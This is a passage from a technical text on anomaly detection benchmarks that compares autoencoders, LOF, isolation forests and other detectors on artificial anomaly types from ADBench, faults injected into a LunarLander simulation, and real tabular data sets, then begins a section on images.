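Real data sets usually contain several types of anomaly, so an average result can hide the types that a detector misses. Researchers can identify these types by generating anomalies of one type at a time. Such experiments can also test the prediction that reconstruction error should catch anomalies that break the usual relations between features but miss extreme or isolated points that keep those relations, like the pump reading at (500, 500). This prediction follows from the fact that reconstruction error measures only an input's distance from the learned manifold.

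### How ADBench makes its anomalies

Han and colleagues started from 47 tabular data sets. They discarded the real anomalies, whose types nobody had recorded, and used a statistical model of the normal points to generate artificial normal points and artificial anomalies.

For local and clustered anomalies, the model is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several elliptical clusters. Enlarging the clusters gives local anomalies, and moving them gives clustered ones.

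Dependency anomalies require a copula, a function that describes how features depend on one another, separately from how each feature varies on its own. The density of a point with *n* features is

*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *f*₁(*x*₁) · … · *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ) · *c*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Here *f*ᵢ is the density of feature *i* alone, *F*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the share of points with a lower value of that feature, and *c* is the copula density. Han and colleagues estimate *c* with a vine copula, which builds up the full dependence from pairs of features. They generate normal points from the full formula and anomalies from the same formula with *c* set to 1, which makes the features independent. On the pump's chart, an anomaly would combine the speed from one moment with the current from another.

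None of these recipes reliably produces extreme points that keep the relations between features. The global recipe draws each feature separately, so it breaks the relations too. The local recipe scatters points in every direction, including away from the manifold. Clustered anomalies can fall on or off the manifold, depending on the data. ADBench therefore tests the first half of the prediction better than the second.

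In an idealised case, normal data have two Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.95. The table gives the calculated recall at a 5% false-positive rate for a linear autoencoder with one latent value and for an elliptic envelope. The last row adds an anomaly type that keeps the relation between the features.

| Artificial anomaly | Linear autoencoder | Elliptic envelope |
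|---|---|---|
| Dependency: features drawn independently | 66% | 60% |
| Global: each feature uniform between −3.3 and 3.3 | 82% | 87% |
| Local: covariance multiplied by 5 | 38% | 55% |
| Extreme: 4 added to both features of a normal point | 5% | 96% |

The autoencoder beats the envelope only on dependency anomalies, and it still misses a third of those because two independently drawn values sometimes match by chance. If the correlation were 0.5, its recall would be only 17%, because violations of a weak correlation are hard to detect.

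### Results by type

Han and colleagues compared 14 unsupervised detectors at their default settings. They trained each one on 70% of the data, with the anomalies left in, and tested it on the rest. Their main results for each type are average ranks by AUROC:

- On local anomalies, LOF came first, significantly ahead of the other detectors.
- On global anomalies, the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour came first.
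- On dependency anomalies, the nearest-neighbour distance came first again, with LOF second.
- On clustered anomalies, the one-class SVM came first, and LOF did poorly.

To test a new detector, Kar, Bordoloi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 46 data sets in *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026). They found a similar pattern, in which nearly every detector did well on global anomalies, while PCA and the one-class SVM were among the best on clustered ones. The table gives means over all four anomaly types.

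| Detector | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.914 | 0.684 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.911 | 0.681 |
| PCA | 0.875 | 0.661 |
| One-class SVM | 0.866 | 0.670 |
| LOF | 0.791 | 0.574 |

LOF has the lowest mean AUROC in this table, 0.791, even though it was among the best detectors on local and dependency anomalies. It beat Kar and colleagues' new detector on those two types, where the new detector scored 0.904 and 0.834 respectively, so LOF can have averaged no more than about 0.71 on global and clustered anomalies. The isolation forest was more even. Its mean was 0.914, so it must have averaged at least about 0.83 on local and dependency anomalies, even if its results on the other two types were perfect.

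LOF probably performs poorly on clustered anomalies because its training data contains anomalies. Han and colleagues resized their data sets to between 1,000 and 10,000 points, of which typically 5% were anomalies. At that rate, even the smallest training set would contain about 35 anomalies. PyOD, the software library they used, gives LOF 20 neighbours by default, so a clustered anomaly's neighbours can all be other anomalies. The same problem affects the nearest-neighbour distance, which Kar and colleagues found notably weak on clustered anomalies. In a separate test, Han and colleagues included each anomaly up to six times, and the AUROC of the unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16%.

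Neither experiment included a plain autoencoder. PCA is the linear substitute, and Han and colleagues describe its score as reconstruction error. However, PyOD's version of PCA keeps every component by default, so there is no reconstruction error to measure. Its score then behaves more like a distance from the centre of the data. This would explain PCA's success on clustered anomalies, but it also makes the result weak evidence about autoencoders.

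DAGMM, the method most similar to an autoencoder in the two experiments, fits a Gaussian mixture to an autoencoder's latent code and reconstruction error together. Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) point out in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that it ranked second from last on global anomalies in ADBench. Han and colleagues used a latent dimension of 1 on every data set, which may partly explain the low rank if that dimension was unsuitable.

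Knowing the type of anomaly can help more than having labelled examples. On local anomalies, almost no detector trained with labels beat LOF, which uses none, even when half or more of the training anomalies were labelled. Local anomalies can differ from normal data in many ways, and a few examples do not cover them all. Clustered anomalies resemble one another, so detectors trained with only a few labelled examples beat the one-class SVM.

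On the 57 data sets with their original anomalies, Han and colleagues found no unsupervised detector that was significantly better than the rest.

ADBench has no method for generating enclosed anomalies. In *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) tested this case with a ring of normal points and anomalies inside it. Nearest-neighbour distance separated the two groups perfectly, while a one-class SVM with default settings had an AUROC of 0.5.

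### Why neighbourhood size matters

ADBench took much of its method from Steinbuss and Böhm's *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020). They made local, dependency and global anomalies from 19 real data sets, with anomalies forming 5% of each artificial set. They ran LOF and a weighted nearest-neighbour distance, each with 5 and 100 neighbours, as well as an isolation forest and a density estimate. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that chance is 0.

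The isolation forest and the nearest-neighbour distance did well on global anomalies, where LOF with 5 neighbours came last. On local and dependency anomalies, LOF with 5 neighbours came first. On dependency anomalies, the isolation forest and both methods with 100 neighbours scored close to 0.

The difference arises because normal points with strongly related features lie close to a thin surface, and a point that breaks the relation may lie only a short way off it. That distance is large compared with the spacing of the five nearest points, but small compared with the width of a neighbourhood of 100. The isolation forest also misses such points, but because it splits the data on one feature at a time.

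Five neighbours is below the minimum that Breunig and colleagues recommend for LOF, but in this experiment the gain on local and dependency anomalies outweighed the extra noise.

*Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes LOF as highly competitive on dependency anomalies made from image embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images. Local anomalies that resembled another class were much harder for all the methods.

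Steinbuss and Böhm also knew the exact distributions behind their artificial data, so they could calculate ideal scores. A classifier that used the distributions of both normal points and anomalies did best, followed by a score based on the true density of normal points alone, then one based on the density of all points together. An unsupervised detector has only the combined data, so even with a perfect density estimate it would do worse than the classifier.

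### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared an autoencoder with seven other detectors on faults deliberately introduced into LunarLander, a simulation in which a software agent has to land a spacecraft. At each step the agent receives eight readings: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rate of rotation, and one for each of the two legs, showing whether it is touching the ground. The agent then fires one of three engines or does nothing. It had learned to land reliably through 210,000 steps of trial and error.

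Mittag and colleagues fitted every detector to 30 normal flights. They then recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults, with up to 500 steps per flight and the fault starting at step 166. They added five of the faults to recordings of normal flights. The other four change how the spacecraft moves and therefore what the agent does, so the researchers introduced them while the agent was flying.

Anomaly scores can drift during a flight even when nothing is wrong, so Mittag and colleagues compared each score after the start of a fault with the score at the same step of a matching normal flight. For a detector based on how quickly similar flights diverge, this correction reduced the mean AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

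The table shows each detector's mean over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm, or 334 if there was no alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
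| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Flight divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The dynamics model predicts the next readings from the current readings and the agent's action, and its score is the prediction error. The time-series detector summarises a moving window of readings with statistics such as the mean, range and slope. Ensemble disagreement is the variance among several models' predictions. The cumulative sum adds up small deviations over time.

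The dynamics model was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones but the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Many faulty steps therefore scored higher than normal ones without reaching the threshold.

The next table gives the detector with the highest AUROC on each fault, along with that detector's false-positive rate and delay.

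| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted and spread out | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
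| Readings delayed by several steps | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Engine control stuck on one action | Density estimate | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| All movements enlarged | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

The autoencoder does not rank first on any fault. Mittag and colleagues' paper reports its mean and range across faults rather than a figure for each one. The autoencoder's false-positive rate at 95% recall was 0.033 on its best fault and 0.949 on its worst, which is no better than guessing. Its delay ranged from 0.2 to 282.2 steps. The paper does not state the latent dimension, and a different one might have changed these results.

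The Mahalanobis distance also performed unevenly across faults. Its AUROC was 0.981 when the readings shifted and 0.889 when the engine control was stuck, both of which push the readings to unusual values. Its mean over all nine faults was 0.649, so it averaged only about 0.57 on the other seven. Mittag and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to data that do not form an ellipse, since two of the eight readings, for example, can only be 0 or 1.

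### Testing the prediction

For a linear autoencoder, the prediction follows from geometry, as the two-feature calculation illustrates. The evidence on ordinary, nonlinear autoencoders is mixed.

The lander's shuffled readings are the closest match to a dependency anomaly, since each reading keeps its usual range of values but no longer fits with the others. Reconstruction error was predicted to do well here, but the time-series features did best. They had an advantage because shuffling also makes the readings jump between steps, which is easy to detect in a moving window. The autoencoder may have done almost as well.

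Delayed readings test the second half of the prediction. Each is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier, so an autoencoder that processes one set of readings at a time should reconstruct it well. The best detector's AUROC on this fault was 0.697, and the autoencoder's was no higher. This supports the prediction only weakly, because the fault was hard for every detector.

Earlier results on images count against the first half. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder often accurately reconstructed images made of mismatched pieces of digits, so broken relations between the parts of an image did not reliably raise its error. Whether an autoencoder detects a broken relation therefore depends on whether a small enough code and suitable training made it learn that relation.

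A direct test would be to train autoencoders with several latent dimensions on ADBench's dependency anomalies and on extreme points that keep the normal relations. Neither ADBench nor *OOD-RL-Bench* does this.

### From artificial anomalies to natural ones

Results on artificial anomalies depend on how strong the experimenters make the anomalies. The dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues enlarged the lander's movements by 15%, and 0.927 when they enlarged them by 120%. Mai and colleagues used ADBench's code for local anomalies but multiplied the covariance by 2 instead of 5. In the two-feature example, that change would cut the linear autoencoder's recall from 38% to 17% and the elliptic envelope's from 55% to 22%.

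A single method of generating anomalies also covers only a small part of its type. ADBench's dependency anomalies break every relation between features, but a blocked pipe might change only the relation between pressure and flow. Steinbuss and Böhm note that features can depend on one another in infinitely many ways, so there are infinitely many kinds of dependency anomaly.

Steinbuss and Böhm checked how realistic their artificial data were by training a classifier to separate normal points from anomalies and testing it on real data. Replacing the real normal points in the training data with artificial ones made little difference when these came from a Gaussian mixture, but replacing the real anomalies with artificial ones made the classifier much worse. This was unsurprising, because they had designed the anomalies to have clear properties, not to look real.

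Even so, their detectors ranked in a similar order on real anomalies and on artificial global ones. One possible reason is that many real anomalies in benchmark data have extreme values. Röchner and colleagues tried a simple detector that counts how many of a point's features fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training data. When trained on clean data, it ranked second of five on ADBench's real anomalies, ahead of the one-class SVM and two neural-network methods, although the differences were not significant. It could not detect ADBench's artificial dependency anomalies, in which each feature taken alone has the same distribution as in normal data.

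Natural anomalies can also belong to several types at once. Mai and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour results on the natural anomalies in Letter, a data set of letter images, with results on artificial anomalies. The correlation was 0.94 for dependency anomalies, 0.84 for local ones and 0.49 for global ones.

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) imitates data with mixed anomalies by giving each data set equal numbers of ADBench's four anomaly types. The mixed data sets were harder than those with a single type, and LOF, the one-class SVM and PCA had almost the same overall scores, even though they tend to miss different types of anomaly.

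## Comparisons on real tabular data

Real data sets are rarely labelled with the types of anomaly they contain. Bouman and colleagues therefore ran 33 detectors on 52 real tables and used the results to sort the tables into groups. The tables have 80 to 619,326 rows and 3 to 1,555 features. Each detector scored the same rows it had trained on, including the anomalies, so the training data was contaminated.

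Bouman and colleagues used no labels to tune the detectors. If a detector had adjustable settings, they ran it with several reasonable choices and averaged the AUROCs. For example, they averaged LOF's results over neighbourhoods of 5 to 29 points and the autoencoder's over nine networks. This average estimates how well a detector works for someone who must choose a sensible setting without having seen any anomalies.

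Bouman and colleagues left out two datasets because nearly every detector scored close to chance on them. The table gives the mean AUROC on the other 50 datasets and on two groups of them, which they call local and global.

| Detector | All 50 | 17 local | 32 global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| Elliptic envelope (MCD) | 0.762 | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| Isolation forest | 0.759 | 0.637 | 0.837 |
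| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| One-class SVM | 0.723 | 0.573 | 0.813 |
| Autoencoder | 0.719 | 0.565 | 0.812 |
| PCA | 0.700 | 0.513 | 0.807 |
| LOF | 0.617 | 0.695 | 0.580 |

The autoencoder performs almost as well as the best detectors on the global tables but only slightly better than chance on the local ones. LOF shows the opposite pattern. Bouman and colleagues conclude that two detectors are enough for data like these: nearest-neighbour distance for local anomalies, and the extended isolation forest for global anomalies or when the type is unknown.

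### How the tables fell into two groups

Bouman and colleagues grouped the tables by comparing their 33 AUROCs. Two tables counted as similar if the same detectors did relatively well on both, even if one table was harder overall. A clustering algorithm then merged similar tables into groups step by step. LOF and its relatives did relatively well in one group and badly in the other. One table, of spinal measurements, fit neither group.

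The names "local" and "global" are an interpretation of this pattern, since nobody inspected the anomalies. Two tables of handwritten digits support this interpretation. Earlier researchers had built one to contain local anomalies and the other to contain global ones, and each fell into the expected group. LOF had an AUROC of 0.98 on the local table and 0.72 on the global one, while the autoencoder had 0.55 and 0.90.

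However, the argument is partly circular, because a table counts as local if LOF and similar detectors did relatively well on it. LOF's higher mean in that group is therefore partly a result of how the group was defined. Bouman and colleagues also warn that the division may prove too simple once researchers add more data sets.

Masking may also explain part of the division. One global table of web connections has 2,211 anomalies among 567,498 rows. The autoencoder, the isolation forest and the elliptic envelope all had an AUROC of about 1.00 on it, but LOF had 0.37 and nearest-neighbour distance only 0.15. The last two used at most 29 neighbours, too few to detect a large group of similar anomalies. LOF did much better in an earlier comparison by other researchers, and Bouman and colleagues think this is probably because those data sets contained fewer anomalies.

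### What the significance tests show

Bouman and colleagues compared detectors with the Nemenyi test, which ranks all 33 on each table and compares their average ranks. Because the test corrects for 528 possible pairs, only large differences are significant. For two detectors to differ at the 5% level, their average ranks must be about 7 places apart with 50 tables and about 13 places apart with the 17 local tables.

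Across all the tables combined, the autoencoder does not differ significantly from any of the four classical detectors: LOF (*p* = 0.72), the elliptic envelope (*p* = 0.82), the isolation forest (*p* = 0.85) and the one-class SVM (*p* = 0.9). Its mean AUROC is 0.10 higher than LOF's, but this difference is not significant because LOF ranks well ahead of the autoencoder on some tables and well behind it on others. The isolation forest's lead over LOF is significant.

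The autoencoder is significantly better than LOF on global tables and significantly worse than nearest-neighbour distance on local ones (*p* = 0.001 for both). On local tables it also scores about 0.13 lower than LOF and 0.14 lower than the elliptic envelope, but these differences are not significant. With so few tables, that is weak evidence that the detectors are equally good. The within-group *p*-values are also somewhat too low, because the same AUROCs determined the groups.

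### Why the autoencoder resembles PCA and the one-class SVM

On 42 of the 50 tables, the autoencoder's AUROC is within 0.05 of PCA's. LOF's is that close to the autoencoder's on only 11.

Small codes probably explain much of the resemblance. The nine networks had one to three encoder layers, each 50%, 30% or 20% as wide as the layer before. For a table with 30 features, the largest code had 15 values, and four of the nine codes had fewer than three. An autoencoder with so little capacity reconstructs many inputs as close to the average, so its error approaches their plain distance from the centre, as in the three-variance example with no latent values.

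Extreme values add to this effect. Bouman and colleagues scaled each feature by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. If an input lies 50 such ranges from the median on one feature, and the network reproduces 90% of that deviation, the remaining 5 ranges give a squared error of 25. This is more than the ordinary variation of dozens of other features combined. So an input with one extreme value will get a high score whether or not the network has learned how the features are related.

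The one-class SVM's settings made it behave similarly. With *ν* between 0.5 and 0.9, at least half of the training points are support vectors. The kernel was also wide enough that, for Gaussian data, two typical points would have a similarity of about 0.33. A weighted average of so many broad similarities mainly measures how far an input is from the bulk of the data.

On a table of data for detecting diseased trees in satellite images, AUROC was 0.34 for the autoencoder, 0.31 for PCA and 0.44 for the one-class SVM, so all three tended to rank the diseased trees as more normal than the rest. The elliptic envelope reached 0.86. This is the pattern to expect if the diseased trees, like anomaly B in the three-variance example, are close to the centre but deviate in a direction in which normal data hardly vary.

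The benchmark may understate how well autoencoders can perform. Fourteen of the 52 tables have fewer than 1,000 rows, which is little data for a neural network. In 22 of them, more than a tenth of the rows are anomalies, and the network learns to reconstruct those too. Averaging over nine networks also mixes suitable code sizes with unsuitable ones. An isolation forest has fewer settings that can badly hurt its results, so averaging lowers its score less. Bouman and colleagues point out that there are no general guidelines for designing a network that will work well on an arbitrary table.

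### Clean training on two larger tables

The autoencoder does much better in *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026), which compares nine detectors on two larger tables, using clean training data. One table describes 45,211 customers whom a Portuguese bank contacted to sell term deposits. Customers who bought one, 11.7% of the total, count as anomalies. The other table contains 74,826 network connections, of which 10% are denial-of-service attacks (attempts to overwhelm a computer with traffic). The results are means over 20 random seeds.

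| Detector | Bank: AUROC | Bank: precision-recall area | Network: AUROC | Network: precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.275 | 0.993 | 0.960 |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.713 | 0.275 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.685 | 0.252 | 0.984 | 0.881 |
| LOF | 0.659 | 0.205 | 0.767 | 0.266 |
| Isolation forest | 0.617 | 0.164 | 0.964 | 0.702 |
| One-class SVM | 0.607 | 0.178 | 0.983 | 0.960 |

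The autoencoder's lead over the classical detectors on the bank data is many times the variation between seeds. On the network data, the autoencoder beats the isolation forest by 0.029 in AUROC but by 0.258 in the area under the precision-recall curve. Niimi also reports F1 at the best threshold, which was 0.933 for the autoencoder and 0.765 for the isolation forest. An F1 of 0.933 means that precision and recall are both at least 0.87, while an F1 of 0.765 guarantees only 0.62. Finding the best threshold requires labels, so an operator without them would probably get a lower F1.

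Several choices in the experiment favour the neural networks. Niimi trained them on 90% of the normal rows, but trained the classical detectors on a random sample of 8,000. Niimi then scored the full tables, so the autoencoder had been trained on most of the normal rows in the test, while the classical detectors had been trained on only 20% of them in the bank data and 12% in the network data.

Data preparation also matters. Niimi replaced each number with one of about five ranges and coded every range as a separate yes-or-no feature, because the Boltzmann machine needs binary inputs. This erases the difference between fairly high and extreme values, which an isolation forest relies on. It also creates many identical rows, and LOF works poorly when a point has many exact copies, which may explain its poor result on the network data.

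Bouman and colleagues tested what appears to be another version of the same bank's records, with 41,188 customers and the original numbers. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.73, the same as in the newer study. The isolation forest scored 0.72, the elliptic envelope 0.77 and the one-class SVM 0.80. Only LOF, at 0.55, was clearly worse than the autoencoder. The autoencoder's large lead over the isolation forest and the one-class SVM in the newer study therefore depends on how the experimenter prepares the data and sets up the other detectors.

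The autoencoder took 17 seconds to train on the bank data, and the isolation forest took 0.12 seconds on its smaller sample. Scoring 1,000 customers took about 5 milliseconds with either method.

### Combining energy with reconstruction error

The study's main subject is the deep Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns an energy to every combination of inputs and hidden units. For binary inputs *v* and two layers of hidden units *h*₁ and *h*₂, the energy is

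*E* = −*v*ᵀ*W*₁*h*₁ − *h*₁ᵀ*W*₂*h*₂ − (a bias term for each layer)

The weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ describe which units tend to be active together, and training lowers the energy of combinations that occur in normal data. To score an input, the detector estimates how active each hidden unit should be, refines these estimates over 10 rounds and computes the energy. A high energy means the input's combination of features is unlike those in normal data.

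Niimi converted this score and the autoencoder's to percentile ranks and averaged them. This raised AUROC from 0.731 to 0.745 on the bank data and from 0.9933 to 0.9953 on the network data, and both gains were significant. Pairing the autoencoder with any of the seven other detectors reduced its AUROC on both tables. The isolation forest, for example, lowered it to 0.692 on the bank data.

Niimi concludes that energy and reconstruction error carry complementary information. This is plausible, since reconstruction error ignores how unusual an input is within the learned manifold. But part of the gain may come from averaging two good models, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Averaging the autoencoder's score equally with a much less accurate one will usually make it worse, and the Boltzmann machine was the only model paired with the autoencoder that was nearly as accurate on the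 bank data. Adding the Boltzmann machine's reconstruction error also helped, by as much as adding its energy on the network data and by a smaller, non-significant amount on the bank data. The study does not test an average of two separately trained autoencoders, which could settle how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

### Range checks inside a classifier

An autoencoder was also the strongest conventional detector in *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026). The paper's own method needs no separate detector if a neural network already classifies the inputs. It records each neuron's outputs on normal data and takes the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles. The anomaly score of a new input is the number of neurons whose output is outside their range.

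On 12 tables, the method's mean AUROC was at least 0.79 for each of three network sizes. The autoencoder came next with 0.76, ahead of 17 other detectors, including LOF, the isolation forest and the one-class SVM. Unlike most tables in older benchmarks, each of these has at least 30 features and several labelled classes of normal data. Hinkamp and colleagues kept only tables on which their classifier was at least 70% accurate, which may favour a method that depends on the classifier.

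Training the classifier mattered less than expected. Range checks on its neurons beat nearly all the competing methods even when its weights were random. Each neuron of an untrained network computes a random mixture of the features, so this version resembles Röchner and colleagues' rule, which counts extreme feature values. Unlike that rule, it can also detect dependency anomalies, because it mixes features.

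Hinkamp and colleagues also tried the method on photographs, using a large image classifier. The normal inputs showed everyday objects, and the anomalies were either optical illusions involving animals or pictures of space.

| Detector | Illusions | Space | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range checks (four variants) | 0.989–0.995 | 0.909–0.963 | 0.936–0.971 |
| Isolation forest | 0.999 | 0.498 | 0.660 |
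| Deep SVDD | 0.883 | 0.676 | 0.683 |
| Autoencoder | 0.947 | 0.186 | 0.427 |

The autoencoder's AUROC of 0.186 on space pictures is probably another case of complexity bias, since these pictures are often mostly black. Because of memory limits, the autoencoder trained on only a tenth of the available images, but training on more photographs of everyday objects would not necessarily make mostly black images harder to reconstruct.

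### Likelihood scores on tables

Simple images cause the same problem for detectors that estimate probability density. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) examines whether it also occurs in tables. The paper uses a normalising flow, a reversible network that converts inputs *x* into points *z* that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The density *p*(*x*) is the density at *z*, corrected for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. A low density marks an anomaly.

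Let *P* be the distribution of normal inputs and *Q* that of anomalies. If the model has learned *P* perfectly, then

(mean log *p* of normal inputs) − (mean log *p* of anomalies) = *D*(*Q*‖*P*) + *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*)

Here *D* measures how much *Q* differs from *P* and is never negative. *H* is the entropy, which is higher for more varied data. If the normal data are much more varied than the anomalies, the right-hand side can be negative. When it is, the anomalies have a higher average density than normal inputs, even under a perfect model.

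More features make this worse. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in normal inputs and 0.5 in anomalies. A density score then has an AUROC of 0.30 with one feature, 0.20 with two and 0.02 with ten. The elliptic envelope would give the same ranking, because Gaussian density falls as the Mahalanobis distance grows.

Tables usually have far fewer features than images, and Kim and colleagues argue that these features are also less strongly related to each other. The estimated intrinsic dimension is at most 2% of the number of pixel values in four standard image datasets, compared with 39% to 81% of the number of features in four example tables. The researchers also reduced photographs to fewer components. A flow trained on CIFAR-100 photographs had an AUROC of 0.084 on house numbers with 1,024 components and 0.349 with 30.

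On the 47 tables of ADBench, with clean training data, the flow had a mean AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 detectors. LOF had 0.817, the isolation forest 0.801, PCA 0.772 and the one-class SVM 0.656. The flow fell below 0.5 on only one table, and no other detector beat it by more than 0.17 on any table. Kim and colleagues did not test a plain autoencoder or the elliptic envelope.

They used the labels to choose one configuration per detector for all 47 tables, so the figures are somewhat better than a user without labels could expect. The results for LOF and the isolation forest are within 0.012 of those that Bershtman and Cohen obtained on the same tables with clean training data. The one-class SVM's result is 0.10 lower, which suggests that its performance depends more on the details of the setup.

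### Two more benchmarks with both kinds of detector

*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller, 2025) compares an autoencoder and 18 other existing detectors with a new method, DEAN, on 121 data sets with no anomalies in the training data. DEAN trains 100 small networks to output 1 for every normal input and scores a new input by how far their outputs are from 1. Nearest-neighbour distance and LOF did best overall, with DEAN slightly behind. DEAN was significantly better than the autoencoder and all but one of the other neural methods.

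DEAN beat a normalising flow, among other neural methods, so the flow ranked below LOF here but above it in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They used labels to choose settings, which may account for some of the difference. Only 57 of the 121 data sets are independent of one another, so the results are weaker evidence than 121 independent data sets would provide.

Klüttermann and colleagues think such benchmarks favour detectors based on distance, since many of the data sets have few features, many rows and simple anomalies. DEAN came first on the larger half of the data sets. They say the autoencoder did worse because its latent dimension is hard to choose, training can get stuck on a network that outputs the average input every time, and inputs with large values tend to have large errors. Averaging many autoencoders hardly improved the results, whereas DEAN improved steadily with more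 networks.

The ranking of detectors changes again when the training data contains anomalies. *ICLAD* (Wei and Armanfard, 2026) compared detectors, including an autoencoder, on 57 data sets with both clean and contaminated training data. A method related to nearest-neighbour distance was one of the best with clean data but dropped sharply with contaminated data. With contaminated data, the elliptic envelope and the isolation forest were among the strongest, and the paper's new method, also called ICLAD, was not significantly better than either.

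ICLAD is a network that learns from millions of artificial tables how to find anomalies, and then scores a new table without further training. This let Wei and Armanfard measure how much training on contaminated tables helps. A version trained only on clean tables had a mean AUROC of 0.840 with clean real data and 0.683 with contaminated real data. The full version, trained on both kinds of table, had 0.840 and 0.752.

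### Anomalies that began as ordinary classes

Most of these tables were made for classification, and a later researcher labeled one or more of the classes anomalous. The choice of class can matter more than the choice of detector. Three of the tables used by Bouman and colleagues come from the same collection of satellite measurements and have 36 features each, but they differ in which kinds of land are labeled anomalous.

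| Table | Share of anomalies | Autoencoder | Isolation forest | Elliptic envelope | One-class SVM | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 20.7% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite | 31.6% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The autoencoder's AUROC ranges from 0.37 to 0.98, depending on which land counts as unusual. The first table is in the local group, and the other two are in the global group.

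The classes chosen as anomalies are not always rare or strange. In nine of the 52 tables, more than 30% of the rows are anomalies, and the figure reaches 75% in a table of voice recordings for diagnosing Parkinson's disease. In the bank data, the anomalies are customers who accepted an offer. Bouman and colleagues noticed that in two tables the supposedly normal class was more varied than the anomalous one, contrary to the usual idea of an anomaly. They swapped the labels in these and in a third table after detectors had scored below chance. The swap is defensible, but it means that what counted as an anomaly depended partly on the results.

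### Averages over unlike tasks

An overall ranking also depends on how many tables of each kind a benchmark includes, so it can change even if every detector performs the same on every table. In the results of Bouman and colleagues, about 35% of the tables in the two groups are local. Based on the group means, the elliptic envelope overtakes the isolation forest once a third of the tables are local, which is why the two are almost level overall. LOF would overtake the autoencoder if about 64% were local.

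Röchner and colleagues see this as a reason to stop looking for the best detector overall. Their rule that counts extreme values did well on average, but it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal data. They propose ranking detectors separately for groups of applications that share properties relevant to detection, such as the type and proportion of anomalies, the kind of data, whether labels are available, and whether the detector must respond immediately.

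Röchner and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are the bigger problem, as in intrusion detection, and AUROC when missed anomalies are, as in medical diagnosis. The choice matters on the network data, where the one-class SVM leads the isolation forest by only 0.019 in AUROC but by 0.258 in the area under the precision-recall curve. Bouman and colleagues considered precision-based measures but used AUROC because they found it more stable and easier to interpret.

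Röchner and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of separate rankings. Many small benchmarks would be harder to compare than one large one, and researchers could pick the group or measure that favors their method. They propose having researchers and users agree on each group's data and measures beforehand, creating a group only if it covers enough applications, and considering whether to merge groups in which the detectors perform alike.

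Users often do not know what type of anomaly to expect, and Bouman and colleagues know of no established way to find out from unlabelled data. Users can more easily establish other properties in advance, such as the number of features, how harmful a false alarm would be, and whether someone has checked the training data. That last property alone would separate the benchmarks where LOF ranks near the top from those where it ranks near the bottom.

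## Comparisons on images and text

Each column of a table has a fixed meaning, such as a customer's age or the current in a pump, but the brightness of a pixel in a photograph depends on where the object stood and how the light fell. Detectors that compare inputs value by value rely on those fixed meanings, so they work less well on images than on tables.

### Distances and splits on raw pixels

Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels high on a black background, so it has 40 white pixels. Moving the stroke two pixels to the right turns those 40 pixels black and 40 others white. If black is 0 and white is 1, the squared distance between the two images is 80, while the squared distance from the original to an all-black image is only 40. LOF, nearest-neighbour distance and a one-class SVM all depend on such distances, under which the all-black image is closer to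 the 1 than a slightly shifted 1 is.

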